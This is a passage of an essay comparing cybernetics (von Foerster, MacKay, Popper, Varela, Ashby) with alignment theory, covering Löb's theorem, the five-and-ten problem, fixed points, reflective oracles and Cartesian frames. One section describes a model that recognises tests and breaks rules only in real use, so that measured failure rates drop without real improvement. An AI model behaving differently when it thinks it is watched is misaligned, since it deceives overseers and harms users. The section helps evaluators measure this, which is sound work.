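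The mapmaker can't avoid this problem by calculating faster, because the builders have time to respond after the map appears. The builders don't need free will to contradict the map, since even a very short program can contradict a prediction by outputting 1 when it receives 0 and 0 when it receives 1. Most predictions don't have this problem because they hardly affect what they predict. An astronomer's computer exerts a gravitational pull on Jupiter, for example, but she can safely ignore it.

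If the builders instead followed whatever map they saw, either map would be accurate. But a prediction that makes itself true can also lead an agent to choose badly.

### How an agent can prove itself out of five dollars

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant describe the situation with two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's code. The universe's program pays out whatever the agent takes:

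- If the agent outputs 10, output 10.
- If the agent outputs 5, output 5.

The agent's program looks for a proof about what each choice would bring:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent outputs 5, the universe outputs x, and if the agent outputs 10, the universe outputs y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. On finding a proof in which x is greater than y, output 5.
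3. Otherwise, output 10.

If the agent searches long enough for a proof, it always takes the five dollars, even though it seemingly must take the ten because there should be no proof that five is better.

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If □P means "the system can prove P", the theorem is

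□(□P → P) → □P.

Löb showed that if the system can prove □P → P (if P has a proof, then P is true), it can prove P itself. A reliable system therefore can't prove □P → P for every sentence P, even though everything it proves is true.

His proof uses a sentence S that amounts to "if S is provable, then P". A system can construct such a sentence using much the same trick as in a quine. Assume the system has proved □P → P.

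1. If S is provable, the system can prove what S states, which is □S → P. It can also prove □S, by checking the proof of S. From these it can prove P. So □S → □P.
2. Combining this with □P → P gives □S → P.
3. That is exactly what S states, so the system has now proved S.
4. Having proved S, the system can prove □S, and line 2 then gives P.

In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence of the agent's form in which x is 5 and y is 0. P then means that if the agent takes the five it gets five dollars, and if it takes the ten it gets nothing. Suppose the agent finds a proof of P. Since x is greater than y, the agent outputs 5, and the universe then outputs 5 as well, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't output 10 and logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false.

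A proof of P would therefore make P true. The agent can work this out from the two programs, so it can prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P. Given enough time, it finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof". The agent takes the five because it has proved that taking the ten would bring nothing, but that statement is true only because the agent takes the five. The proof contains no false step, so thinking for longer won't expose one. The mistake was using the logician's "if" to decide what would happen if the agent acted differently.

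Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated", because their agent takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what the two actions pay and then take the better one. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the ten, since it is easy to prove that taking the ten pays ten. But a spurious proof can also be short, and it doesn't get much longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. If the universe's program calculated the same payments in a long and complicated way, the shortest proof would skip the calculation and be spurious, so this agent does well only when its universe is simple.

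### Why doubt and experiment don't cure it

A natural reply is that no real agent can be certain what it will do, because even if it knows its own program perfectly, its hardware could fail. This doubt also avoids the division by zero that stopped the robot from considering a drive over the rug.

However, doubt doesn't guarantee sensible expectations. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the same mistake within that 95%. Or suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The probability of damage given that it goes right is then 1, so it expects going right to be a disaster, because a damaged agent would do many other foolish things. If it always goes left for this reason, it has learned nothing about the right-hand path.

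The agent could instead try each action occasionally and see what happens. Researchers call this epsilon-exploration, after the Greek letter that stands for a small probability. It works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat those occasions as special and learn nothing from them about its normal choices. To prevent this, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent that becomes too sure which action it will take should take a different one.

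An agent can still learn the wrong lesson from exploration. For example, an agent might apply for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its code. If it steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may see no point in punishing a single anomaly. The agent could then conclude that stealing is worthwhile. But if it adopted stealing as a normal policy, the interviewer would see that in the code and not hire it. The agent's mistake would be to judge a predictable policy by the result of an unpredictable theft.

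People seem to make such choices without solving this problem. Someone who knows that she will take the ten may find it hard to imagine taking the five, and might think "I'd have to be blind!" This absurd thought does no harm, because she still concludes that taking the five would be bad. The formal agent makes an equally absurd prediction about taking the ten, so it never takes it.

An agent faces a further difficulty when another agent can predict its action and tell it the prediction. If the agent always does the opposite, the predictor must either be wrong or keep quiet. But if the agent would go along with either of two predictions, the predictor can control what the agent does by choosing which one to announce. The agent can defend against this by deciding beforehand how it will respond to anything it might learn.

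A card game shows why this can matter even when nobody announces anything. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she would like to show it and lose nothing. But if she always showed low cards, Bob would know that a hidden card was high, so she would lose a dollar on every high card and 50 cents on average. If she commits to never showing her card, Bob can only say one-half, and she loses 25 cents every time.

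### Trusting one's own future proofs

Löb's theorem also limits how far an agent can trust its future self. An agent that plans to rely on its later reasoning would like to know that whatever it proves tomorrow will be true. If it will use the same formal system tomorrow, it would have to prove □P → P for every sentence P. By Löb's theorem it could then prove every sentence, including 0 = 1, so its system would be inconsistent.

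Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the "Löbian obstacle" in a 2013 draft. An agent can avoid it by trusting only successors that use a weaker proof system, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. The methods that avoid this loss so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that seek a good enough result rather than the best one.

### MacKay's description of your brain

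In 1960, the British brain researcher Donald MacKay published an argument about prediction and choice, "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice", in the philosophy journal *Mind*. He also explained it to a Christian audience in a talk called *Man as a Mechanism* (MacKay, 1960). He imagined a "super-scientist" who can see everything in your brain, work out what you are about to decide and write it down. The scientist then seems to know the truth about your decision before you have made it.

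MacKay asked what would happen if you believed the paper. If it describes the part of your brain that controls your metabolism, believing it makes no difference. If it describes the part that controls your breathing, reading it may excite you and make you breathe faster, but the scientist can allow for this and write a description that will be right once you have read it. If it also describes the part that has to take in the description, MacKay thought the scientist couldn't allow for the effect, because whatever he writes will change that part's state.

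For MacKay, a truth is something anyone would be right to believe. You would be wrong to believe the scientist's prediction, so it isn't the truth, even though the scientist can rely on it while he keeps it to himself. MacKay thought you would be right to believe instead that you have a decision to make, and that it won't get made unless you make it. This argument works even if physics determines everything in your brain. MacKay also thought that random events in brain cells were the wrong sort of indeterminacy to support responsibility.

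MacKay claimed that a complete prediction of your choice can't remain correct if you believe it, but his argument shows only that it *need not*. A description of your brain as it was before you read the paper will be out of date afterwards. But the scientist could try to describe the state your brain will be in after you read it, as he did with your breathing, and MacKay gives no good reason why the attempt must always fail. If you love porridge and the paper predicts that you will choose porridge, you may well believe it and choose porridge.

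Rummens and Cuypers also reject MacKay's account of truth, on which a prediction is true only if it would stay correct whether or not the person it concerns learned of it and believed it. They find this implausible because revealing a prediction can be one of the causes of what happens next. Suppose a detective predicts that a thief will come to a bank at noon, and the thief does. The detective was right, even though the thief would have stayed home if he had known about the prediction.

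Major C. W. Hume, a member of the audience, asked whether the scientist could get round the argument by lying. The scientist might calculate that a stubborn man will choose prunes if told he will choose porridge, then write down "prunes" and tell the man "porridge". MacKay replied that the scientist couldn't claim that the man ought to believe what he was told, and that the private prediction, like the mapmaker's diary, might fail if the scientist shared it.

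Hume also asked whether a computer program could be in the same position. MacKay agreed that a programmer could set up the logical side of it, but he held that a computer handles "only the symbolic tokens of beliefs", so the question of their truth for the computer doesn't arise. He thought it a logical mistake to say that any machinery believes things.

MacKay belonged to the Ratio Club, a British dining club for people interested in cybernetics. David Norman's *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay* (2004) reproduces a group photograph of him with Alan Turing and Ross Ashby, and discusses an early paper by MacKay on "mindlike behaviour in artefacts".

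### Popper's predictor and Löfgren's language

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a machine can't completely predict its own future, even in the deterministic world of classical physics. According to Rummens and Cuypers, his reasons included that a physical predictor can't describe its own act of describing and can't contain enough information about itself. These reasons resemble the size limits that make Emmy's self-model incomplete.

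Popper also used Gödel's theorem. He imagined a computer that will be asked tomorrow whether the information it then has is consistent, and asked whether it could predict today if it will be able to answer. Gödel's theorem prevents it from settling the question tomorrow, and Popper concluded that it can't predict the outcome today. Rummens and Cuypers reply that we could build a predictor that answers all such questions with an error message, which it could easily predict. They add that Popper seems to have admitted that his arguments weren't fully convincing.

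Perhaps his most useful idea for this comparison is what he called a "one-way membrane", which would let a predictor collect information about a system without affecting it. No physical predictor can have a perfect one. Alexei has something like it, because his thoughts can't affect the video game until he presses a button. Emmy doesn't, because she thinks inside the world she is trying to predict.

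Popper wrote about predicting machines, but his tie to cybernetics is weak. He worked out these ideas while returning to the foundations of quantum physics and presented them at Princeton in 1950, with Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr in the audience.

Lars Löfgren, a Swedish information theorist, has a much stronger tie to the Biological Computer Laboratory. *Von Foerster made Illinois a cybernetics "nerve center"*, an account of the laboratory, lists him among those who made extended stays there. His *An Axiomatic Explanation of Complete Self-Reproduction* (Löfgren, 1968), published from the University of Illinois, gave axioms for a special form of complete self-reproduction.

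Löfgren (1996) argued in *Shadows of Language in Physics and Cybernetics* that no language can completely describe how it is interpreted. A richer language may describe how people interpret a poorer one, as an English manual does for a programming language, but then the English needs interpreting too. Löfgren allowed that people can copy and transmit sentences as strings of symbols. Similarly, a quine can print its entire text without defining what "print" means.

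He based this partly on the claim that descriptions are finite but interpretations need not be. That isn't enough, because "the whole numbers" is a short description of something infinite. A better basis is Alfred Tarski's proof in the 1930s that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. The proof's implications for English, which has no exact rules, are less clear.

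Löfgren applied his argument to von Foerster's aphorism that descriptions of observations should reveal the properties of the observer, a view Löfgren labelled "post-objectivity". He concluded that this is impossible if "reveal" means describing those properties completely and the observer's own descriptions are among the things to describe. He thought that weaker versions could work in a hierarchy of languages, where one language describes another.

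In *Holistic Cybernetics*, Löfgren (2008), who had worked at von Foerster's laboratory, discussed a 1955 letter in which the physicist Wolfgang Pauli expected science gradually to lessen the observer's detachment. Löfgren stressed that Pauli hadn't asked for detachment to disappear. In Löfgren's view, a description can include the observer only in part, because including the observer completely would require complete self-description, which no language allows.

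### Do they come closer than von Foerster?

Von Foerster wanted a theory of the brain to account for how it came to be written, but he didn't ask what would happen if the theory predicted its author's next decision and she read the prediction. MacKay asked almost exactly that, and his answer depends on the difference between what an onlooker and the chooser can believe about a choice. Demski and Garrabrant rely on a similar difference when they say that decision puzzles look easy from outside, so on this problem MacKay is closer to them than von Foerster is.

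But MacKay's test would not prevent the agent's mistake in the five-and-ten problem. He asked whether a prediction remains correct when the agent believes it. The spurious proof passes because the agent's belief in P keeps P true. The agent loses five dollars through a belief that it is right to hold, so it lacks a way to compare the ten dollars with the five. MacKay told people that they were right to think they had a decision to make, but he didn't say how to calculate what each option would bring. He also refused to treat machines as believers, so he would probably have objected to calling the program's proof a belief.

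Popper came closer to the physical side of embedded agency because his predictor is a machine with limits on what it can know about itself. Löfgren's argument resembles the Löbian obstacle. He denied that a language could fully describe its own interpretation, and Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system from proving in general that its own proofs are reliable. But Löfgren's argument does not include an agent that makes choices, and the resemblance may exist because both limits belong to the line of logic that began with Gödel and Tarski.

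Popper wrote 24 years, and MacKay 14 years, before von Foerster distinguished first-order from second-order cybernetics. Their work can support the claim that people in or near early cybernetics saw part of the problem, but not that second-order cyberneticists did. Löfgren belongs to the later movement, and his main contribution here was to show why its members couldn't achieve everything they wanted.

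### When a model recognizes a test

A developer who tests an AI model is also predicting how it will behave once people use it. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness." Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes half of the tests, the developer will measure a failure rate of 5%. If the next version recognizes 90%, she will measure 1%, although it behaves no better with real users.

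She observes the model's behaviour under one condition and needs to know about its behaviour under another, much as in the security guard's experiment. This differs from the liar-like case of the road map, because the model doesn't have to know what she predicts or want to prove her wrong. She can make the tests harder to tell from real use, or check whether the model's written reasoning mentions a test. She can see the danger with simple arithmetic, without Löb's theorem or a theory of the observer. To find out how large the danger is, she has to measure how often the model recognizes her tests and whether it then behaves differently.

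## Do fixed points solve the same problem in both traditions?

A mapmaker can't publish a correct map if a road has only two possible routes and the builders always take the one he didn't print. A forecaster who predicts a percentage may do better, because she can look for a number that will still be right after people react to it. Such a number is a fixed point, a value x that an operation f leaves unchanged, so that f(x) = x. Social scientists used fixed points for this purpose in 1954. Von Foerster later used them to explain why we perceive objects, and alignment theorists use them to give agents consistent beliefs about one another.

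### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954) considered a pollster whose forecast influences voters. Some may join the candidate who seems to be winning, and others may rally to the one who is behind. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani treated the same problem more generally in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954).

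Suppose a candidate's share of the vote will be

result = 0.7 − 0.4 × forecast,

because a good forecast persuades some of her supporters to stay at home. If the pollster publishes 0.7, she gets 0.42. If he publishes 0.42 instead, she gets 0.532. A forecast F that comes true has to satisfy F = 0.7 − 0.4F, which gives 1.4F = 0.7 and F = 0.5. No other forecast comes true.

Both papers used a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer to show that a correct forecast exists under much more general conditions. If the pollster forecasts a single percentage, the result can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%. So if the result changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal at some point. Brouwer's theorem extends this to several numbers at once, such as the shares of several candidates.

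The theorem fails without the condition about jumps. Suppose the candidate gets 60% of the vote whenever the forecast is 50% or less, and 40% whenever it is higher. Then no forecast comes true. The theorem also doesn't identify the forecast that will come true when the condition holds. To find it, the pollster has to know how voters will react.

MacKay argued in 1960 that a scientist couldn't allow for the effect of a complete prediction on the person who believed it. The 1954 result suggests he was wrong when the person's response varies continuously with the prediction.

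### Objects as stable results

Von Foerster gave his talk *Objects: Tokens for (Eigen-)Behaviors* in Geneva in June 1976, for the 80th birthday of the psychologist Jean Piaget. The text is in von Foerster (2003), a collection of his essays. He began with a loop in which a creature's movements change its sensations and its sensations guide its next movements. He combined these steps into a single operation, COORD, which turns one observation into the next:

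obs₁ = COORD(obs₀), obs₂ = COORD(obs₁), and so on.

If the observations settle on a stable value, that value satisfies obs = COORD(obs). Von Foerster called such a solution an eigenvalue, from the German *eigen* ("own"), or an eigenbehaviour if it is a behaviour that stays the same.

Von Foerster's simplest example is "divide by two and add one", or x → x/2 + 1. Starting from 10, this gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25, and so on towards 2. Each step halves the distance from 2, the only number the operation leaves unchanged. Von Foerster started from 4 and from 1 and approached 2 both times. He stressed that the result does not depend on the starting value.

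Not every operation does this. For x → ax + b, where a isn't 1, the fixed point is b/(1 − a), and each step multiplies the distance from it by a. Repetition therefore leads to the fixed point from every starting value if a lies between −1 and 1. The pollster's formula has a = −0.4, so if he kept replacing his forecast with the result it would produce, he would get 0.7, 0.42, 0.532, 0.487, 0.505 and so on, approaching 0.5. For a curved function, the same test applies near a fixed point, with the slope there in place of a.

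The operation x → 1 − x has slope a = −1. Starting from 0, it alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Its fixed point is 1/2, but repeating the operation never reaches it from any other number.

Von Foerster thought the objects we perceive are names, or "tokens", for stable results of this kind. For example, someone feeling for a mug in the dark moves her fingers, notices what they touch, and moves them again until they settle into a grip. For him, "mug" is her token for that stable pattern. He saw that this seemed to make objects purely private. He answered that an object becomes objective when one person supposes there is another like himself, who supposes the same in turn. They can then use the object as a token for a space they share.

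The appendix to his talk includes less tidy cases. When repeated, the operation x → e^(cos x) ends up alternating between about 2.445 and 0.464, each of which produces the other. Von Foerster used this as a model of two people whose behaviours sustain each other. Neither number is a fixed point of the operation itself, but each is a fixed point of performing it twice. He also considered the sentence "This sentence has … letters", which is true if the gap contains "thirty-one" or "thirty-three". But no number makes "This sentence is composed of … letters" true. Writing "thirty-six" gives a sentence of forty letters, and correcting it to "forty" gives one of thirty-six.

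Von Foerster therefore knew that a fixed point might not exist, and he introduced eigenvalues with the words "should there exist". But he was wrong to claim that they are always discrete, with gaps between them. He reasoned that a small disturbance will either die away or lead to another eigenvalue. Under x → 1 − x, a disturbance from 0.5 to 0.6 does neither, because the values alternate between 0.6 and 0.4 forever. Another of his own examples is differentiation, the operation that gives a curve's slope at every point. It leaves eˣ unchanged, as he says, but also 2eˣ and 2.001eˣ, and there are no gaps between such solutions. The error matters because discreteness was one of the properties he thought eigenvalues shared with objects.

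Von Foerster admitted that he had made his main point only "suggestively", though he thought more time and space would make it rigorous. The largest gap is that he never specified COORD for a real creature. Without that, the theory can't predict which objects a frog or a person will perceive, or how long perception will take to settle. Fields, Hoffman and colleagues, in *Eigenforms, Interfaces and Holographic Encoding* (2017), are sympathetic to his approach but note that a proof that stable forms must exist doesn't identify them. They suggest that evolution selects the forms, so that perceived objects carry information about how an action will affect the creature's fitness. This proposal is more specific, but it comes from evolutionary biology, not the mathematics of fixed points.

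### A third value for the liar

The mathematician Louis Kauffman, in *Eigenforms* (2003), presents von Foerster's objects as tokens for behaviours but adds that this doesn't deny an underlying reality from which they come. In *EigenForm*, he connects the idea with several parts of mathematics, including the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that the logician Alonzo Church devised in the 1930s. It provides a fixed point for any operation F. Define a function G by

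G(x) = F(x(x)),

which means "apply x to itself, then apply F". Now apply G to itself:

G(G) = F(G(G)).

G(G) is therefore a fixed point of F. The method is closely related to a quine and doesn't require anything to converge, but functions must be able to take themselves as inputs, as programs can. If F is "not", G(G) amounts to the liar sentence. The expression exists, but a computer that tried to find its truth value would never finish.

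Varela gave the liar a value in *A Calculus for Self-Reference* (1975). He started from George Spencer-Brown's *Laws of Form* (1969), a calculus with two values that correspond roughly to true and false. Von Foerster had reviewed that book for the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a magazine of tools and ideas. Varela added a third value for expressions that refer back to themselves. In the terms of ordinary logic, if the third value is A, the main rules are:

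- not-A = A
- A or true = true
- A or false = A
- A or A = A

The liar sentence L and its negation can therefore both have the value A. But "L or not-L" then also has the value A, so it is no longer true.

Varela's solution is exact, and anyone can check it, but it depends on leaving out an operation, "isn't true", that would turn true into false and turn both false and A into true. This operation would leave none of the three values unchanged, so a sentence that applied it to itself would be paradoxical again. The calculus is consistent because nobody can write that sentence in it.

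### An oracle that sometimes flips a coin

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions an ordinary program can't. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines one that can answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. Given a program M and a number p, it answers 1 if the probability that M outputs 1 is above p, and 0 if that probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

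Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether q, the probability that the program outputs 1, is above 1/2. The program then does the opposite, outputting 0 if the oracle returns 1 (yes) and 1 if it returns 0 (no).

- If q is above 1/2, the oracle always answers 1. The program then always outputs 0, so q = 0, which is a contradiction.
- If q is below 1/2, the oracle always answers 0. The program then always outputs 1, so q = 1, which is also a contradiction.
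- If q is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random. The program outputs 1 whenever the oracle answers 0, so the oracle has to answer 0 half the time.

The only consistent value of q is 1/2, so the oracle has to behave like a fair coin. If the program instead asks whether it outputs 1 with a probability above 0.3 and then does the opposite, q has to be 0.3, and the oracle has to answer 1 with a probability of 0.7.

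The oracle's random answers fill the kind of gap that left one of the elections without a correct forecast. The program would output 1 for certain when q is below 1/2 and 0 for certain when q is above it, so its output jumps at 1/2. At that point the oracle can use any odds, which lets the program output 1 with any probability from 0 to 1, including the required 1/2. The mathematician Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to operations that, like this one, allow a range of results. Fallenstein and colleagues applied a version of Kakutani's theorem to all programs at once to prove that a reflective oracle exists. They also showed how to find the right odds for a finite set of programs that make a limited number of queries, by solving an ordinary game. A single program with one query requires a game with three players.

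The proof doesn't establish that the oracle is unique. A program that asks the same question and then follows the oracle's answer could output 1 always, never or half the time without contradiction. Different reflective oracles will give different answers about it, just as either map would be accurate if the builders followed whichever one they saw.

A random answer wouldn't have helped the mapmaker. Suppose he prints a 50% chance that the road will go north, and the builders go north whenever the printed chance is 50% or less. They will then certainly go north, so 50% is wrong. A program with a reflective oracle can't contradict a prediction this way because it can't find out whether a probability is exactly 1/2. More queries can narrow the range but never give the exact value. Reflective oracles therefore avoid paradox in much the same way as Varela's calculus, by making one kind of question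 impossible to ask.

### Players who consider each other possible

Fallenstein and colleagues were mainly interested in games. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player could perfectly predict the other's definite choice, the loser would always have chosen differently. Game theorists resolve this with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In the equilibrium of this game, each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

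This solution normally begins with a list of the players, but Fallenstein and colleagues observe that in the real world players are no more fundamentally special than "rocks or clouds". In their version, each player is an ordinary program in the world, and the oracle supplies the randomness. They proved that such players always reach a Nash equilibrium and that every equilibrium of a game is produced by some oracle.

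Their agent needs a description of what each action would cause. In one example, action 0 brings $20 and action 1 brings $15. Suppose the agent values these results at 0.8 and 0.6. It consults the oracle about a coin that shows 1 with a probability of

(0.6 − 0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.4.

This is below 1/2, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. The agent avoids the mistake of the five-and-ten problem because it is given the consequences of both actions in advance. Adding the oracle doesn't show how the agent could have worked them out from inside the world.

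Players usually have to learn how others behave. In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that in an infinitely repeated game, Bayesian players will eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium if each has a "grain of truth", meaning that each assigns some probability to what the others actually do. The grain of truth problem is to find a wide class of strategies that contains the best strategy for a player who considers every strategy in the class possible. If the class lacks this property, two such players could each use a strategy that the other had ruled out.

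It is easy to find a small class of strategies that includes a player's best strategy against the others in the class. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players repeat this game and consider only strategies that cooperate until a chosen round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects the other to defect first in round 10 does best to defect in round 9, and that strategy is also in the class. But this solution covers only one game. The class of all strategies that a computer can carry out is much wider, but the best strategy for a player who considers all of them may be one that no computer can carry out.

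Reflective oracles avoid this problem. A player can estimate another's probabilities by asking the oracle whether they are above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. This avoids running the other player's program, which would never finish if both players did it. Choosing between two actions takes one more query, so the best strategy is still one that a program with the oracle can carry out.

In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein published the first general solution of this kind. But *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2016 paper didn't fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The 2016 paper concentrated on players who don't know the game and who sometimes act on a hypothesis chosen at random. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers,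 so the criticism is partly of their own work.

The newer paper proves that Bayesian players who know the rules of a repeated game will eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. It also proves that if the players don't know the rules, each becomes almost certain to play nearly the best response to the others.

All the players must share one reflective oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that their result is only as natural as this assumption. The assumption can matter a great deal, for example when two drivers meet on a narrow road. They will pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. If they know each other's programs, a shared oracle selects one of these equilibria for them, or possibly a third in which they choose sides at random and sometimes crash. Real drivers have no such oracle, so they need a convention that somebody has to establish.

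Meulemans and colleagues met a similar problem when they built an agent that predicts universes containing agents like itself. Those agents use the same predictor, so the predictor has to make consistent predictions about its own use. They noted that such a predictor was not guaranteed to exist, then proved that it does.

### Prices that leave no profit

Logical induction, the 2016 method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem at every step. The method treats the probability of a statement as the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true. Imaginary traders, which are simple programs, buy and sell tickets at those prices. The method should set prices that the traders can't exploit, but what each trader buys depends on the prices.

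Suppose the market raises each price by the number of tickets the traders want to buy and lowers it by the number they want to sell, keeping it between zero and a dollar. If the traders' orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a set of prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, the traders can't profit because buyers pay a dollar for a ticket that never pays out more than that, and sellers receive nothing. A computer can find prices close enough to the fixed point to run logical induction, though far too slowly for practical use.

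The method can also handle a variant of the liar paradox, "Today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents." The price of such sentences approaches 50 cents as the days go by. A trader who bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above could exploit the market, but the method doesn't allow traders to switch so abruptly from buying to selling.

### A stable perception and a consistent belief

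These methods all look for a value that an operation leaves unchanged, but they need it for different reasons:

| | What stays unchanged | Why it exists | Does repetition lead to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenbehaviour | A pattern of sensation and movement | Von Foerster assumed it for perception | It must, or the creature won't perceive the object |
| Varela's third value | The value of a sentence that denies itself | Varela added it to the calculus | No, because negating "true" repeatedly only alternates |
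| Election forecast | The published percentage | Brouwer's theorem, if voters' responses have no jumps | Only if voters don't respond too strongly |
| Reflective oracle | The odds of every answer | A version of Kakutani's theorem | Not in general, and the proof doesn't need it to |
| Logical induction | The day's prices | Brouwer's theorem, if traders' responses have no jumps | Not necessarily, so a program searches for them |

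Von Foerster needed convergence because he was describing a process in a living creature. A fixed point like that of x → 1 − x would be useless to him, since the creature would never reach it. Alignment theorists need a belief that remains correct when the agents it describes take it into account. For the program that does the opposite of what the oracle says, 1/2 is the correct probability, even though repeatedly applying the program's rule would never lead there.

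A stable perception can also be false. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, however long we stare at them. This perception is stable in von Foerster's sense, but measuring the lines shows that it is wrong. The oracle's probability for a program, by contrast, has to match how often the program outputs 1. This match doesn't guarantee good decisions, since the agent in the five-and-ten problem also had a consistent belief.

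The theorems about reflective oracles and grains of truth are proved, but only for ideal agents. Von Foerster's arithmetic is also correct, but his claim that perception works the same way is an analogy. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani had applied fixed points to people's reactions 22 years before his talk, so the general technique was not unique to cybernetics.

Varela came closest to the later work, giving a self-denying sentence a consistent value forty years before Fallenstein and colleagues did something similar for programs. But an agent that has to bet needs probabilities. The two programs that did the opposite of what the oracle said, with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3, output 1 with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. A ticket that costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if the program outputs 1 is worth buying when the bet is on the first program, but not when it is on the second. From Varela's third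 value, the agent would learn only that both programs deny themselves.

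## Who decides where the agent ends and its environment begins?

A reflective oracle can answer questions about every program in a world, but its answers don't identify which programs are agents. If players are no more special than rocks or clouds, as Fallenstein and colleagues observed, something else has to separate them from their surroundings. In cybernetics, the usual answer is that an observer separates them. Ross Ashby gave a good argument for this that also shows why the observer can't put the boundary just anywhere.

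### Ashby's pendulum

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) considered how a scientist would find the law of a pendulum 40 cm long. She pulls it 30° to one side, lets go and records its angle every quarter of a second. The readings are 30°, 10° and −24°, so 10° seems to lead to −24°. To check this, she holds the pendulum at 10° and lets go. A quarter of a second later it is at 3°.

Suppose a pendulum swings through 10° and is later released from rest at 10°. Someone who records only the angle can't tell these cases apart, even though the pendulum moves differently afterwards. Ashby defined a system as a list of variables rather than a physical object, because any object has endlessly many properties, including its temperature, its chemical impurities and the bacteria on its surface. The experimenter changes the list until each state leads to only one next state. For the pendulum,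 adding the angular velocity to the angle achieves this, but adding the mass of the bob doesn't.

One of Ashby's exercises gives rules for another pendulum, with x as its angle, y as its angular velocity, and x′ and y′ as their values one second later:

x′ = ½(x − y), y′ = ½(x + y)

If the angle x is 10 and the pendulum is at rest, the next angle is 5. If x and y are both 10, the next angle is 0. So it takes both x and y to determine what happens next.

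Ashby concluded that "it is we who decide, ultimately, what we will accept as 'machine-like'". But he also wrote that only certain sets of facts allow this kind of prediction, and that finding them can be a major discovery. For example, rats on apparently suitable diets behaved unpredictably until Frederick Gowland Hopkins added vitamins to the list of variables.

Later accounts put more weight on the choice. The dictionary on the Principia Cybernetica Web, a reference site for cybernetics, credits Ashby with defining a system as variables "selected by an observer", and adds that in cybernetics a system is an observer's construct. In the pendulum passage Ashby wrote "experimenter", and his experimenter is not one of the variables, which makes the passage first-order cybernetics. The idea that an observer chooses the system is older than cybernetics. The same dictionary quotes the physicist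 J. W. Gibbs, who died in 1903, calling a system any part of the universe that we choose to separate in thought from the rest.

### Spencer-Brown's divided world

A boundary also has two sides, and someone has to say which is the inside. In *Laws of Form*, Spencer-Brown illustrated this with an imagined expression covering the Earth, with one bracket running round the Equator and two others following the coasts of Australia and New Zealand's South Island. On paper, we read such an expression from outside the outermost bracket, but on a globe no bracket is outermost. Readers in London, Cape Town, Melbourne and Christchurch would therefore see four different expressions, so the writer has to indicate where the observer is.

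Spencer-Brown then turned to the physicist, who is made of the particles he describes. From this, Spencer-Brown inferred that the world is constructed "in order" to see itself. To do so, it must cut itself into at least one state that sees and at least one that is seen, so "it will always partially elude itself".

The claim about purpose doesn't follow, because a world can contain physicists without existing for the sake of physics. The claim that the world eludes itself is right in one sense, since no part of the world could store a complete record of it. But the part that sees can still examine itself, as a physicist does when she studies a scan of her own brain.

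Demski and Garrabrant wrote something very similar about their embedded agent, Emmy. Alexei can poke the universe and see what happens, but "Emmy is the universe poking itself." Both remarks describe a thinker as a part of the world interacting with the rest of it. Anyone who believes that people are made of ordinary matter could have this idea, so the resemblance is weak evidence that one remark came from the other.

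The two remarks also lead to different problems. Spencer-Brown was explaining why the world's view of itself is incomplete, and he assumed that a world that sees has already divided itself. Demski and Garrabrant then ask how to formalize "choosing" when the chooser is part of what she is choosing about. Nobody has drawn the boundary between Emmy and her environment for her. With the two robots that run one program, for example, whether she thinks she controls both depends on how she draws that boundary.

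### Turning the table on its side

In 2020 Garrabrant proposed a mathematical language in which the boundary can move. His *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) starts with a set W of possible worlds and treats any division into agent and environment as a "frame" that someone imposes on it. A Cartesian frame is a triple

C = (A, E, ·), where · : A × E → W.

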